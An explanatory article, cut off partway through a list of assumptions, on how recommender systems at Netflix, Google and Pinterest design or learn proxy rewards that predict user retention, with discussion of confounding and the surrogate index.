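# Learning a proxy reward for recommender systems from user behaviour and retention

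## What a proxy reward is, and why retention is hard to train on directly

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each person, such as films, podcasts, news stories or products, from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. Most large systems now learn how to choose. After each recommendation, a program computes a reward, which is a number based on what happened next, high if things went well and low if they didn't. A training algorithm then adjusts the system so that later recommendations earn higher rewards.

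A recommender system records within minutes or days whether a user clicked, played, gave up or finished. The operator usually cares about whether the user keeps coming back, which takes longer to observe. Netflix, for example, sells monthly subscriptions, and *Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) measures the value of a recommender there by the increase in member retention. But retention makes a poor training signal, so operators instead train on a proxy reward, which is a score that a program computes for each recommendation from the user's observed behaviour. Engineers mostly write the formula for that score by hand. Researchers, many of them at the companies that run these systems, have asked whether an algorithm could learn the formula from data that link behaviour to later retention.

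### The recommendation loop

The standard simplified model of a recommender is the contextual bandit. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines (once called one-armed bandits) and can learn what each one pays only by pulling its lever. In the contextual version, the gambler also gets some information before each pull.

In each round, a user visits the recommender and the system records a context $x$, such as what the user has watched before, their country and the time of day. The policy $\pi$, the rule for choosing what to show in a given context, picks an item $a$. The user responds to the item or ignores it, and a program turns the outcome into a reward $r(x,a)$. Periodically, a training algorithm uses the accumulated rounds to change $\pi$ so as to raise the average reward expected over future visits, $\mathbb{E}[r(x,a)]$.

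Netflix, for example, uses a bandit to choose among several images for each show, as Yan describes in *Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations and Search*. The bandit's context is the user's viewing history, country, language and the day of the week, and its reward is the number of minutes the user plays the show after seeing the image. Netflix chooses titles for the homepage in much the same way. AI Council's talk abstract, *A Multi-Armed Bandit Framework for Recommendations at Netflix*, describes a system that links each member's response to the recommendation that preceded it and frequently updates its policies using feedback from a recent window of time.

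In this loop, the system learns only about the items it showed. People interact more with items the page displays prominently, the next model trains on those interactions, and the bias can grow with each round. Steck and colleagues report that adding a little randomness to the recommendations helps break this cycle, if the system also records the probability of showing each item. Training can then give extra weight to responses to items that the old policy rarely picked.

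A contextual bandit treats each visit as a separate problem. Reinforcement learning, the more general framework, optimises a whole sequence of interactions with one user and accounts for how today's recommendation changes how well tomorrow's will work. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) draws this contrast in describing podcast recommendation at Spotify. A bandit can account for the future only through its reward $r$, so the operator has to include any long-term effects they care about in $r$.

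### Why not just reward retention?

Retention means whether, or how often, a user comes back or stays subscribed over a stated later period. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) defines it formally as a variable $\mathcal{R}_{u,t}$ that equals 1 if user $u$ returns and is active within a window $\Delta$ after time $t$, and 0 otherwise. The operator chooses the length of $\Delta$, and a window that suits an app people open every day would not suit a monthly subscription.

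An engineer could train on retention directly by setting $r = \mathcal{R}_{u,t}$, but the reward would arrive late. With a 60-day window, the newest usable training example is two months old, so it contains no information about titles released since. The signal is also scarce, because a monthly subscriber makes only one decision to renew or cancel per month. In that month, the subscriber may scroll past several hundred recommendations, all of which would receive the same 0 or 1.

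The deeper problems concern cause and effect, which researchers can study with an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, except for the version they get. Maystre and colleagues ran an A/B test on a banner on Spotify's home screen. The test ran for a week in twelve markets, and each user received one recommendation, for a podcast show they had never played. In the control group, the policy picked the show with the highest predicted probability of a listen. In the main treatment group, it first multiplied that probability by one plus the expected number of later days on which the user would return to the show. Two other groups received simpler variants. The researchers then followed all the users for sixty days.

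What such a test estimates is a treatment effect, the change in an outcome that the product change caused. In the simplest case it is the average outcome in the treatment group minus the average in the control group. It describes averages only, because no user lives through both versions. In the banner test the treatment reduced the number of first listens, which is what the control policy was built to maximise, and increased the minutes that users spent with the recommended show over sixty days by 81 per cent. The number of days on which they played it rose by 32 per cent. (These figures leave out the 37 per cent of users for whom all the policies would have picked the same show.)

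An 81 per cent effect is very large, but it covers only listening to the one show on the banner. In a second test, Maystre and colleagues changed the ranking of a whole row of podcasts, pinned it near the top of the home screen for nine weeks, and measured all podcast listening in the app. By the eighth week, total minutes were 1.7 per cent higher. The two interventions differ, so the change in outcome may not explain the whole drop from 81 to 1.7 per cent. Still, one would expect a smaller effect, because the further an outcome is from the recommended item, the more it depends on other causes. The decision to keep a subscription is much further from the recommendation than total podcast minutes are.

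A policy learns from individual recommendations, each a much smaller intervention than nine weeks of a prominent row. Suppose 90 per cent of subscribers renew, and showing a better title once raises that by a hundredth of a percentage point. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions (5 per cent significance, 80 per cent power), a test would need about 140 million users in each group to detect the difference. If the effect were ten times larger, the test would still need 1.4 million users per group to compare just two titles, and a policy has to make such choices for every title and every kind of user. Maystre and colleagues compare the task to trying to improve someone's diet by measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. They add that large A/B tests often can't distinguish the effects of even large, lasting changes to recommendations from the natural noise in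 user behaviour.

Even without the noise, it would be hard to decide which recommendation deserves the credit. For example, a listener discovers a podcast through a search result, sees it again on the home screen a week later, and two months later is playing every episode. The credit could go to the search result, the reminder on the home screen, or an earlier playlist that got the listener interested in podcasts. The search result may have been worth showing only because the system could be relied on to show the reminder later, and in a large company different teams often run search and the home screen.

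### Proxy reward and proxy metric

The literature does not carefully distinguish between two stand-ins for retention, proxy rewards and proxy metrics. A proxy reward is a score for one recommendation, used to train the policy. Teams use a proxy metric, which is a short-term measure averaged over users, to decide whether to launch a new version. They compare the average in the two groups of an A/B test and launch if the new version improved it. The usual reason for using proxy metrics, given on Netflix's research page, is that the primary objective may be insensitive or delayed.

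According to askgib's *A Brief History of Netflix Personalization (Part One, from 1998 to 2006)*, early Netflix's high-level measure was retention, but retention took years to move, so the team tracked the percentage of members who rated at least 50 movies in their first two months. That percentage is a usable proxy metric, because a team can change the sign-up page, see whether more new members reach 50 ratings, and decide whether to keep the change. It can't train a policy as it stands, because it doesn't measure which of the films on a member's screen was a good one to show. An engineer could turn it into a proxy reward by giving the policy a point each time a recommendation leads to a rating. The policy would then learn to show films that people are quick to rate, most likely famous ones they saw years ago, which might not help them find something to watch tonight.

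A proxy reward is also optimized much harder than a proxy metric. A team uses a proxy metric perhaps a few times a month, to judge finished versions that people designed for sensible reasons. A training algorithm applies a proxy reward to millions of recommendations and searches a huge range of policies for the one that scores highest. That search may find and exploit a flaw that would be harmless in a proxy metric. Evidence that a measure works as a proxy metric therefore doesn't show that it is safe to train on.

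The sources differ in their terminology. Steck and colleagues call clicks and plays short-term proxy metrics, but they are discussing what the model trains on, so they mean proxy rewards. *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems* (2021) uses "proxy reward" only for the immediate signals themselves, such as likes, clicks and dwell time. The wider sense, any score computed from such signals, is more useful because most of the difficulty lies in combining them.

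### Designing the reward by hand

*Reward innovation for long-term member satisfaction* (Tang, Pan, Wang and Basilico, RecSys 2023) describes how Netflix combines signals from member behaviour into a proxy reward, and a 2024 company post, *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, explains the approach at more length. The reward is a function $r(\text{user}, \text{item})$ of what the member did with the recommended title, such as whether they played it, completed it, or gave it a thumbs up or down.

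The simplest such function gives 1 for a click or a play and 0 for anything else. A policy trained on it maximises the click-through rate. Netflix treats this as a strong baseline, but it is well known that pushing it too far promotes clickbait. Other services have started with something similar. *Deriving User- and Content-specific Rewards for Contextual Bandits* (2019) describes a music streaming service whose bandit counted a recommendation as a success if a numeric measure of the response passed a fixed threshold. Spotify's podcast test set the threshold for a listen at 30 seconds, which is easy to compute but does not distinguish people who found a favourite show from people who disliked it after half a minute.

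Adding more behaviours to the reward helps, but someone then has to choose their weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of every thousand members who see one title, 100 press play and 10 finish it, while out of every thousand who see another, 60 press play and 36 finish. If the reward is 1 for a play plus $w$ for a completion, the first title scores $100 + 10w$ and the second $60 + 36w$, so the first scores higher when $w$ is below about 1.5 and the second when $w$ is above it. The right $w$ depends on how much a completion matters, relative to a play, for whether the member stays. The counts of plays and completions don't measure this, and in a hand-designed reward an engineer chooses $w$ by judgement.

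Companies also design the signals themselves. Justin Basilico, who leads the homepage team at Netflix, explained on the podcast Recsperts that the company replaced star ratings with thumbs partly because members used thumbs more, and partly because thumbs made it clearer that Netflix was asking for members' own opinions of a title. It later added a double thumbs up to distinguish titles people loved from titles they liked.

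Netflix calls the work of improving its proxy reward formula reward engineering. The team forms a hypothesis about which behaviour signals satisfaction, writes a new proxy reward that expresses it, trains a new policy on that reward, and runs an A/B test comparing the new policy with the current one. Each cycle tests one idea, takes real engineering time and ends in a live experiment, because better results on historical data do not reliably carry over to real members. Netflix has plenty of ideas to test, and *From Hypothesis to Member Satisfaction* (Joshi, Kohli and colleagues, 2024) identifies prioritising them as the hard part. To decide which to try, the team uses correlations, causal inference from observational data and pooled results of earlier A/B tests. Microsoft's *Inferring rewards through interaction* describes crafting reward functions in general as laborious, even for experts.

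A richer reward also brings back some of the delay that a proxy was meant to remove. A member may start a series tonight and finish it in five weeks, and many members never rate anything with a thumbs up or down. Waiting for the full record leaves the policy out of date and weakest on new titles, while training sooner makes every unfinished series look abandoned. This problem is common among companies that retrain their models often. In *Counterfactual Reward Modification for Streaming Recommendation with Delayed Feedback*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who clicks on a coupon at once but buys later, so a model retrained in between learns from incomplete labels.

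Netflix predicts the feedback that has not yet arrived. A separate model estimates it from what the member has done so far, and the program computes the reward from observed and predicted feedback together. With the formula above and $w = 3$, a member who has watched two episodes and has an estimated 40 per cent chance of finishing the series contributes a reward of $1 + 3 \times 0.4 = 2.2$. If the program counted the series as unfinished, the reward would be 1. The estimate improves as more days of viewing come in. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach to choosing new content to recommend, using a model that predicts the delayed reward from all the information obtained so far.

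Predicting retention in the same way would deal with the delay and remove the need for a formula, but the prediction would hardly differ between one title and another, because it would mostly reflect what sort of member this is. A prediction that the member will finish a series is at least about the series that the policy recommended.

### From hand-written to learned rewards

The 2024 post ends with several open questions, including whether a good proxy reward could be learned automatically by correlating behaviour with retention. In the example, this would mean learning $w$ from data. The obvious method is to collect a few million user histories, look at who stayed, and give the most weight to the behaviours that best predict staying.

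The obstacle is confounding, where a third factor drives both the behaviour and retention, so the two are correlated even if neither causes the other. Free time is the factor usually suspected. Suppose half of all members have plenty of it, and that 80 per cent of these finish a series in a given month and 95 per cent renew. Of the busy half, 20 per cent finish and 85 per cent renew. Suppose also that finishing has no influence on renewing. Among members who finished a series, 93 per cent will renew, and among those who did not, 87 per cent. A method that set reward weights from these figures would give completions a large reward because of the six-point gap, but a policy that produced more completions would not retain any more members. Joshi and colleagues mention the further complication that the recommender's past choices of what to show, and to whom, have shaped the data.

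How much this matters depends partly on the data, which can come from three sources. Ordinary behaviour logs are by far the most plentiful, and the example above applies to them in full. Past A/B tests largely avoid the problem, since free time is equally common in both groups. But each product change gives only one treatment effect on behaviour and one on retention, so even several hundred tests provide only several hundred data points. The third source is a user's whole history of interactions, treated as a sequence instead of a table of totals. *PrefRec* (2022) trains a reward function on preferences between these behavioural trajectories, to avoid designing one by hand. The trajectories still come from the logs, so users with more free time will tend to have the ones that look best.

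## Finding behaviours in the logs that predict return, and rewarding them

A recommender's logs already record what each user did and when they came back, so they are the cheapest place to look for a proxy reward. Google and Pinterest have both searched their logs this way, using roughly the same procedure:

1. Choose a retention outcome. Both companies picked a change, an occasional visitor becoming a regular one.
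2. Fix a starting group of users who visit about equally often. Otherwise the model mostly learns that regular visitors go on visiting regularly.
3. Compute candidate behaviours for each user, such as how many items they finished or how many topics they explored. These have to come from before the outcome period, or the model can read part of the answer off its inputs, an error that engineers call feature leakage.
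4. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the behaviours.
5. Rank the behaviours by how much they contribute to the prediction.
6. Turn the best ones into rewards.
7. Train a policy on the new rewards and compare it with the current policy in an A/B test.

The first five steps describe people over days or months, but a reward has to score a single recommendation. In step 6, somebody has to turn those descriptions into a score for each recommendation, and the procedure includes no rule for doing so.

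### Google: occasional visitors who became regulars

Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, gave an early statement of the method. They worked at Google, on a platform with billions of users that they don't name. They took 20 weeks of logs and cut them into ten buckets of 14 days. A low-frequency user was someone who visited on fewer than $A$ days in a bucket, and a high-frequency user someone who visited on more than $B$ days, in each case for at least two buckets. (The company kept $A$ and $B$ secret.)

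About 2 million users started as low-frequency, and 2.3 per cent of them had become high-frequency by the end. When the researchers extended the period to 40 weeks, the median time to change was 14 weeks. A reward based on the change itself would arrive about three months late and be zero for nearly everyone.

The researchers measured what people consumed by sorting items into 10,000 topic clusters, grouping items that the same users tended to consume one after another. They computed the candidate behaviours for each user and bucket: the variety of topics, the share of items the user had consumed before, the share they consumed for long enough to suggest real interest, the share of topics they returned to repeatedly, and the average time between satisfying visits to the home page, the search page and the item pages.

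Their main measure of variety was entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of a user's consumption $S$ that falls in topic $i$, then

$$D_{\text{entropy}}(S) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

A user who divides their attention equally between two topics has an entropy of 0.69, compared with 1.61 for five topics. Entropy rises with the number of topics, but also when a user spreads their attention more evenly over the same topics. To separate these effects, the researchers computed a second measure, $D_{\text{KL}} = D_{\text{entropy}} - \log C$, where $C$ is the number of topics the user engaged with. It is zero when attention is evenly divided and falls below zero as the user favours some topics over others.

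Users who became regulars showed rising entropy and falling $D_{\text{KL}}$. They explored more topics while concentrating more on some of them. The share of topics they returned to repeatedly rose from 15.3 to 46.9 per cent. Some of that increase is bound to happen when people visit more, because they have more chances to come back to a topic.

The predictive model therefore used only the first four weeks, when everyone in the group was still an occasional visitor. Its inputs were each user's behaviour in the second bucket and the change in that behaviour since the first. The model was a random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 200, each fitted to a random sample of the data.

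The forest reached an AUC of 0.691 on users who were not in its training data. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen user who became a regular than to a randomly chosen user who did not, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the top-scoring tenth of users would contain a little over a quarter of the future regulars. Only about 6 per cent of that tenth would become regulars, compared with 2.3 per cent of all users.

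The result is modest, but return is hard to predict even for models built only to predict it. *Break the Inaccessible Boundary* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that predicts whether people will keep returning to the app after an advertisement brings them back. The paper's baseline scored 0.73 over one day and 0.69 over seven. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a similar score is respectable for a prediction based on a few behaviours recorded months in advance.

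In a finer comparison at Google, Wang and colleagues split the users into six bands by the number of items they had consumed in the first 14 days, and fitted the model again within each band. The AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.63. Smaller samples may explain part of the drop. More likely, most of it occurred because the starting group was less uniform than it looked and the first model had been identifying the people who already consumed more.

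In every band, the time between homepage visits was the most important input, and entropy or its recent change was among the top five. The researchers chose these two behaviours as the basis for rewards.

The ranking did not determine either choice. A random forest's importance score measures how much an input helps to separate the two groups but not in which direction, so the researchers had to get the direction from separate plots. In those plots, future regulars touched more topics but spread their attention less evenly. Rewarding entropy encourages both breadth and evenness, so it partly encourages the opposite of what the regulars did. Someone else reading the same plots might have rewarded only the number of topics.

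Another problem is that the homepage measure, the time between satisfying visits to the home page, is very close to the outcome, which is how often someone visits. It probably predicts frequent visits five months later because people who visit often tend to keep doing so. It may still be a useful reward, since it is available much sooner, but the operator can learn little from it about which recommendations bring people back.

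### Turning two predictors into rewards

Google's recommender used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which already had a reward based on the user's response to each item and those that followed. Wang and colleagues left that reward in place and multiplied it. Writing $R^o_t$ for the original reward at step $t$, the entropy version was

$$R_t = R^o_t \cdot \exp\big[m\,(D_{\text{entropy}}(S_t) - D_{\text{entropy}}(S_{t-1}))\big],$$

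where $S_t$ is the user's last two weeks of consumption including the current item, and $S_{t-1}$ is the same history without it. The constant $m$ sets the strength, and the researchers found that 5 worked without much tuning. With $m = 5$, an item that raises entropy by 0.1 has its reward multiplied by $\exp(0.5)$, about 1.65. An item that lowers entropy earns less than before.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, an unfamiliar item that the user ignores gets zero reward. The policy therefore can't collect reward by filling the page with obscure topics, and has to find new topics that people engage with.

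The size of the multiplier depends heavily on how much the user has consumed. Suppose each item belongs to one topic, and a user has eight items on football and two on cooking in the window. If the next item is about gardening, entropy rises by 0.26 and the multiplier is about 3.65. If it is about football, the multiplier is about 0.88. For a user with a hundred items in the same proportions, one gardening item raises entropy by only 0.05, and the multiplier is about 1.29. So the formula rewards variety most for people who have consumed least. Google wanted to reach these people, but the system knows least about their tastes.

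The homepage reward was simpler:

$$R_t = R^o_t \cdot \big[1 + c \cdot \mathbb{1}(T_{\text{revisit}}(S,\text{Home}) < T_0)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the user consumes the item and then, within a time $T_0$, returns to the home page and finds something satisfying there. Otherwise it equals 0. The researchers tried 5, 10 and 20 for $c$, and 10 worked best. With that value, any item a user consumed before such a return earned eleven times its usual reward, whether or not it contributed to the return.

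Both rewards did well in live A/B tests. Under the entropy reward, a general measure of enjoyment and a proxy metric for long-term visiting frequency both rose, and the gap between the groups widened during the experiment. Users also consumed content on a growing number of topics. Under the homepage reward, people visited more often, and most of the increase came from low-frequency users. The number of satisfying items users consumed also rose, which is some evidence that the policy wasn't just producing brief, pointless visits.

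These results are encouraging, but incomplete. The researchers had selected behaviours that predicted a change over five months, and they don't report whether the new rewards made that change more common.

### Pinterest: the pivot day

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, from July 2026, describes a larger version of the same search. On Pinterest, people browse images called Pins and save the ones they like. Tapping a Pin opens an enlarged view, called a closeup, with related Pins underneath, and users can go from one Pin to another for a long time.

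Each example in Pinterest's data is one user on one day, which the team calls the pivot day. The user must have been active on at most one day in each of the two weeks before it. The example counts as a success if the user is then active on at least three days in each of the two weeks after. About 4 per cent of the low-engagement population meets that standard. The outcome is known two weeks after the behaviour, which is a practical advantage over Google's design, where it takes months. But it is also a weaker test, since a single holiday project could keep a user active three or four days a week for two weeks.

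The team started from 174 measures of activity, including impressions (Pins shown), closeups, saves, clicks, search effort and variety. They combined these to get about a thousand candidates, and fitted a random forest to hundreds of thousands of pivot days. The forest's AUC on held-out data was 0.65 to 0.70, about the same as Google's.

Raw counts caused trouble, because people who see more Pins do more of everything. The team therefore compared two ways of scaling each behaviour. One asked how high the day's figure ranked in the user's own history. The other first divided the number of actions by the number of impressions, and then subtracted the user's usual rate:

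$$\hat{x} = \frac{a}{I} - \operatorname{median}\left(\frac{a}{I}\right)_{\text{previous two weeks}},$$

where $a$ is the number of actions and $I$ the number of impressions.

Several behaviours looked positive by rank but negative by rate: Pin clicks, light engagement with many categories, the variety of Pins from which people started exploring, and the variety of surfaces they used (parts of the Pinterest app, such as the home feed or search). Saves, Pin-to-Pin exploration and deep engagement across varied content stayed positive.

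An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. On a short visit, a user sees 50 Pins, clicks 5 and saves 1. On a long visit, the same user sees 300, clicks 18 and saves 9. Suppose users more often return to regular use after long visits. Then the numbers of clicks and saves both predict return. But the click rate is lower on the long visit, at 6 per cent compared with 10, while the save rate is higher, at 3 per cent compared with 2. So if the analysis divides by the number of Pins seen, clicks predict return negatively, while saves still predict it positively.

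The Pinterest team concludes that the behaviours that changed sign mostly reflect broad, shallow browsing. That seems right, but the negative correlation for clicks doesn't show that clicks drive people away. If seeing many Pins predicts return, and clicks grow more slowly than impressions, then clicks per impression will correlate negatively with return even when clicks are harmless. The result for saves is more convincing, because their correlation stayed positive despite the same division. The baseline is also limited, because these users had been active on at most two days in the previous two weeks, and their "usual rate" is based only on those days.

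The team looked for the same pattern within sessions. After a user saved a Pin from a closeup in the home feed, the session went on for an expected 7.8 further page views, compared with 4.45 for a user who had just reached the home feed. People who had longer sessions also came back sooner, by a median of about 2.2 hours when the team divided sessions at five minutes. The team then links deeper actions to longer sessions, longer sessions to quicker returns, and quicker returns to retention. It acknowledges that each link is a correlation, and such links don't imply a correlation between the first step and the last. People who save a lot could have long sessions, and people with long sessions could return quickly, without the savers being the ones who return.

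### Three downstream rewards

The Pinterest team used these findings to define three kinds of reward, which they call downstream rewards because each depends on what a user does after the recommended Pin.

One rewards deeper sessions. If the user's later steps are $i = 1, 2, \dots, n$, the reward is

$$\mathbb{R}^{\text{eng}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1} r_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is positive if the user saved, downloaded or took a screenshot of something at step $i$, and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, gives less credit to actions further from the original recommendation. If every such action is worth 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a Pin that leads to a save at the next step and a download three steps after that earns $1 + 0.9^3$, about 1.73. The formula leaves room for different actions to have different values, but the random forest does not supply them.

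The negative reward penalises shallow closeups, in which a user opens a Pin, leaves almost immediately and takes no significant action afterwards. They are about as common as saves, so they provide plenty of data about what people didn't want.

A third reward goes to Pins that introduce a new use for Pinterest, such as a first recipe for someone who had only looked at furniture. A Pin counts as new if it does not closely resemble any of the user's existing clusters of interest, and it earns the reward only if the user engages with it.

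The team did not retrain the whole recommender by reinforcement learning. Pinterest's ranking model already had several outputs, known as heads, each of which predicts one response to a Pin. For the deeper-session and negative rewards, the engineers added new heads and included their predictions in the ranking score:

$$\text{score}(x) = w_1 p_1(x) + w_2 p_2(x) + \dots + w_N p_N(x).$$

Each of the $N$ heads contributes its prediction for Pin $x$, multiplied by its own weight. The shallow-closeup head has a negative weight. The new-use reward instead doubled the weight of the relevant examples in training.

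Pinterest therefore still has to choose $w$, as with hand-designed rewards, but now at a higher level. It uses HyperOPT, a program that tries many settings to find good ones. The team then picks weights that keep immediate engagement about the same and improve measures related to retention.

The home feed tests each used 1.5 per cent of traffic and produced the following gains. Core users are the more active users, and a successful session is one with at least one meaningful action, such as a search, a closeup or a save.

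| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, non-core users | Time spent, core users | Time spent, non-core users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Shallow-closeup penalty | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New uses | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

The deeper-session reward also raised weekly active users by 0.1 per cent. When Pinterest extended it to the models that rank notifications, weekly active users rose by about 0.11 per cent. On search, the share of searches that led to a meaningful action rose by 0.25 per cent. The team had to change little to use the reward on these different surfaces.

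### The one-second penalty

The shallow-closeup penalty did not work the first time. The Pinterest team had to choose how short a closeup must be to count as a rejection, so they used historical data to compare thresholds of half a second, one second and two seconds. The half-second threshold gave too few examples to have much effect, and the two-second threshold included too many closeups that were not rejections. They launched with a one-second threshold for all users.

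Overall figures for the home feed improved, but when the team measured for longer, they found retention and engagement drifting downwards among non-core users. The penalty had also shifted activity within the app, with more people going from the home feed into Pin-to-Pin exploration and less engagement elsewhere.

The team went back to the data and found that the chance of a later save, click or download rose sharply once a closeup lasted about a second for core users, but only about half a second for non-core users. A 0.7-second closeup by a non-core user was therefore often followed by one of these actions, and the penalty had been teaching the model to stop showing such Pins.

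The replacement used a threshold of one second for core users and half a second for the rest, and the team retuned the penalty's weight in the ranking score. In a month-long test, successful sessions rose by 0.16 per cent, unsuccessful ones fell by 0.40 per cent, and users hid and reported fewer Pins. Daily and weekly active users now trended upwards in both groups. Because the team changed the thresholds and the weight together, the test can't separate their contributions to the recovery. When the team later added a similar penalty to the model that ranks related Pins, where people look for longer, the best threshold was two seconds.

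The offline analysis had recommended the threshold that failed, and the first aggregate results seemed to confirm it. It hurt the less active users, whose return the pivot-day model was built to predict. Pinterest caught the problem only because it kept the test running and broke the results down by type of user.

### How much did the data decide?

In both projects, people proposed the candidates and designed the rewards, using data to help choose among the candidates. Google's researchers listed about twenty inputs, had a model rank them, picked two and invented a multiplier for each. Pinterest's list was about fifty times longer, but mostly because it combined a smaller set of measures that engineers already had. Its rewards are also only fairly loosely based on its ranking. Saves and Pin-to-Pin exploration ranked near the top and appear in the deeper-session reward, but the shallow-closeup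 penalty is based mainly on a separate analysis of how long people look at Pins.

Neither team used the predictive model to set the size of a reward. A random forest could in principle estimate how much an extra save changes the predicted chance of return, and an engineer could use that estimate as the reward for a save. The teams were wise not to do this, because the estimate would include all the confounding in the logs. Wang and colleagues argue that a behaviour is more likely to be causal if it stays important across different groups of users. This check helps guard against chance correlations, but a confounder such as free time could make the same behaviour important in every group.

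Pinterest automated some of the work of reward engineering, though an engineer still has to come up with each idea. In its first system, any change to a reward formula meant recomputing a huge table, and a new idea took about three weeks to reach an experiment. The team then stored each user's day as a sequence of events and had a program compute rewards from it during training, which cut that time to about two days.

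The candidates don't transfer easily between services, either. The Pinterest team judged Google's measures of repeated and high-quality consumption a poor fit for a product that people use to look at pictures. Entropy might have been a worse fit, since earlier attempts to make Pinterest's recommendations more diverse had reduced clicks and saves by more than 1 per cent (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025, *Save, Revisit, Retain*). A new service would probably have to find and test its own candidates.

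The search might also need signals that no combination of logged behaviours, such as clicks and saves, can provide. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people straight after a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The roughly 64,000 survey answers, from 18 countries, predicted next-day return better than engagement signals did, and the advantage was greatest for people with little history on the platform.

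It is harder to say whether the search is worth the effort compared with an informed guess. Jiang and colleagues, also at Pinterest, guessed that someone who saves a Pin and later goes back to look at it has found something valuable. They studied how such revisits related to later activity, and added a head that predicts whether a user will save a Pin and revisit it, mostly within a week. They gave this prediction 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, the number of active users rose by 0.10 per cent.

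That is about the same gain as Pinterest got from screening a thousand candidates. The comparison is rough because the two projects changed different surfaces and ran for different lengths of time, and the guess was an informed one. Still, these results don't show that screening finds much better rewards than experienced engineers do. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness that their proxy shares with the screened ones. People who revisited a saved Pin sooner were more active over the following month, but this may only mean that active people come back sooner.

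### What the gains amount to

Most of the gains in these papers are in engagement. This limits the evidence most for successful sessions, Pinterest's main measure, because a session can qualify by including a save or a download, and the deeper-session reward also rewards saves and downloads. An increase in successful sessions shows that the policy learned what its reward encouraged, which is necessary but is weak evidence of better retention. The Pinterest team reports that successful sessions correlate with weekly active users in its internal data, but this is the same kind of correlational evidence that the work was meant to improve on.

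The gains in weekly active users, about 0.1 per cent, are more direct evidence. On a service with 500 million users, that would be half a million people, so the companies have good reason to care. But only very large experiments can detect an effect of this size, and few operators can run them.

*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) describes a ranking change at Wantedly Visit, a job-matching service where recruiters browse recommended candidates and message the ones they like. The team fitted a model to the service's logs and found that candidates who had received few recent messages were likely to leave. They therefore ranked candidates with fewer than three recent messages higher, if they were a plausible match for the job, and reduced the boost for anyone who already appeared often in recruiters' lists.

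The experiment ran for four weeks, with about 3,000 recruiters and 20,000 candidates in each group. Some candidates counted in both groups because recruiters from either could see them. The odds of leaving were 4.3 per cent lower with the boost, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.128$). Those figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 10 per cent lower to about 1 per cent higher, so the boost may have worked quite well or not at all. Companies rarely publish inconclusive tests like this one, so the procedure probably works less often than the successes at Google and Pinterest suggest.

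The length of the tests is a further limit. Pinterest's home-feed tests mostly ran for three to four weeks, which is long enough to see whether more people show up in a given week. Google's occasional visitors took a median of 14 weeks to become regulars, so a four-week test can't show whether a reward has made that change more likely.

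## What must be true for a correlation with retention to guide a recommender

Google and Pinterest used their logs to find promising behaviours, but people chose the size of each reward. Suppose an engineer also calculates the size from the logs. Any confounding would then affect the reward directly. For example, suppose a service has 500 heavy users, of whom 60 per cent finish a show in a given month and 90 per cent stay subscribed, and 500 light users, of whom 20 per cent finish a show and 50 per cent stay. In both groups, finishing a show has no effect on whether a user stays.

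The logs contain 400 finishers, 300 heavy and 100 light. Of these, 320 stay (80 per cent), compared with 380 of the 600 other users (63.3 per cent). An algorithm that set rewards from these totals would value a finished show at 16.7 percentage points of retention. Now suppose a policy trained on that reward doubles the number of light users who finish a show, from 100 to 200. Based on the reward, the service should keep about 17 more subscribers, but it keeps the same 700 as before.

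### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025), an economics paper, sets out when a prediction of this kind would be correct. Its method is meant to estimate the effect of programmes such as job training on people's later working lives without waiting years for the results. The method combines two datasets. The experimental sample records each person's treatment and short-term results, but not the long-term outcome. The observational sample, which is usually older, records short-term results and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment. For a recommender, these could be a recent A/B test and last year's logs.

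Let $W$ be 1 if a user gets the new version and 0 if they get the current one. $S$ is the user's behaviour during the test, $X$ is what the service knew about them beforehand, and $Y$ is whether they stay. $P$ is $E$ for people in the experimental sample and $O$ for people in the observational one. The surrogate index is

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\; X=x,\; P=O\,],$$

the average retention, in the old data, of people with characteristics $x$ who behaved in way $s$. The analyst computes the index for everyone in the A/B test and subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's. If the index is a linear regression, the estimated effect on retention is

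$$\hat\tau = \gamma_1 \Delta_1 + \gamma_2 \Delta_2 + \dots + \gamma_k \Delta_k ,$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the effect of the new version on behaviour $j$, and $\gamma_j$ is the weight of that behaviour in the regression.

An engineer would use these $\gamma$s to learn a reward from logs. A policy that earns $\gamma_j$ each time a user shows behaviour $j$ in effect maximises the index, so if the index is wrong about a product change, the reward will be too.

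Athey and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct under three assumptions:

1. Unconfoundedness: $W \perp\!\!\!\perp \big(Y(0),Y(1),S(0),S(1)\big) \mid X,\,P=E$. The symbol $\perp\!\!\!\perp$ means "is independent of", and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are what the user would do with the new version and with the current one. Among people with the same characteristics, which version someone gets has nothing to do with how they would behave or whether they would stay.
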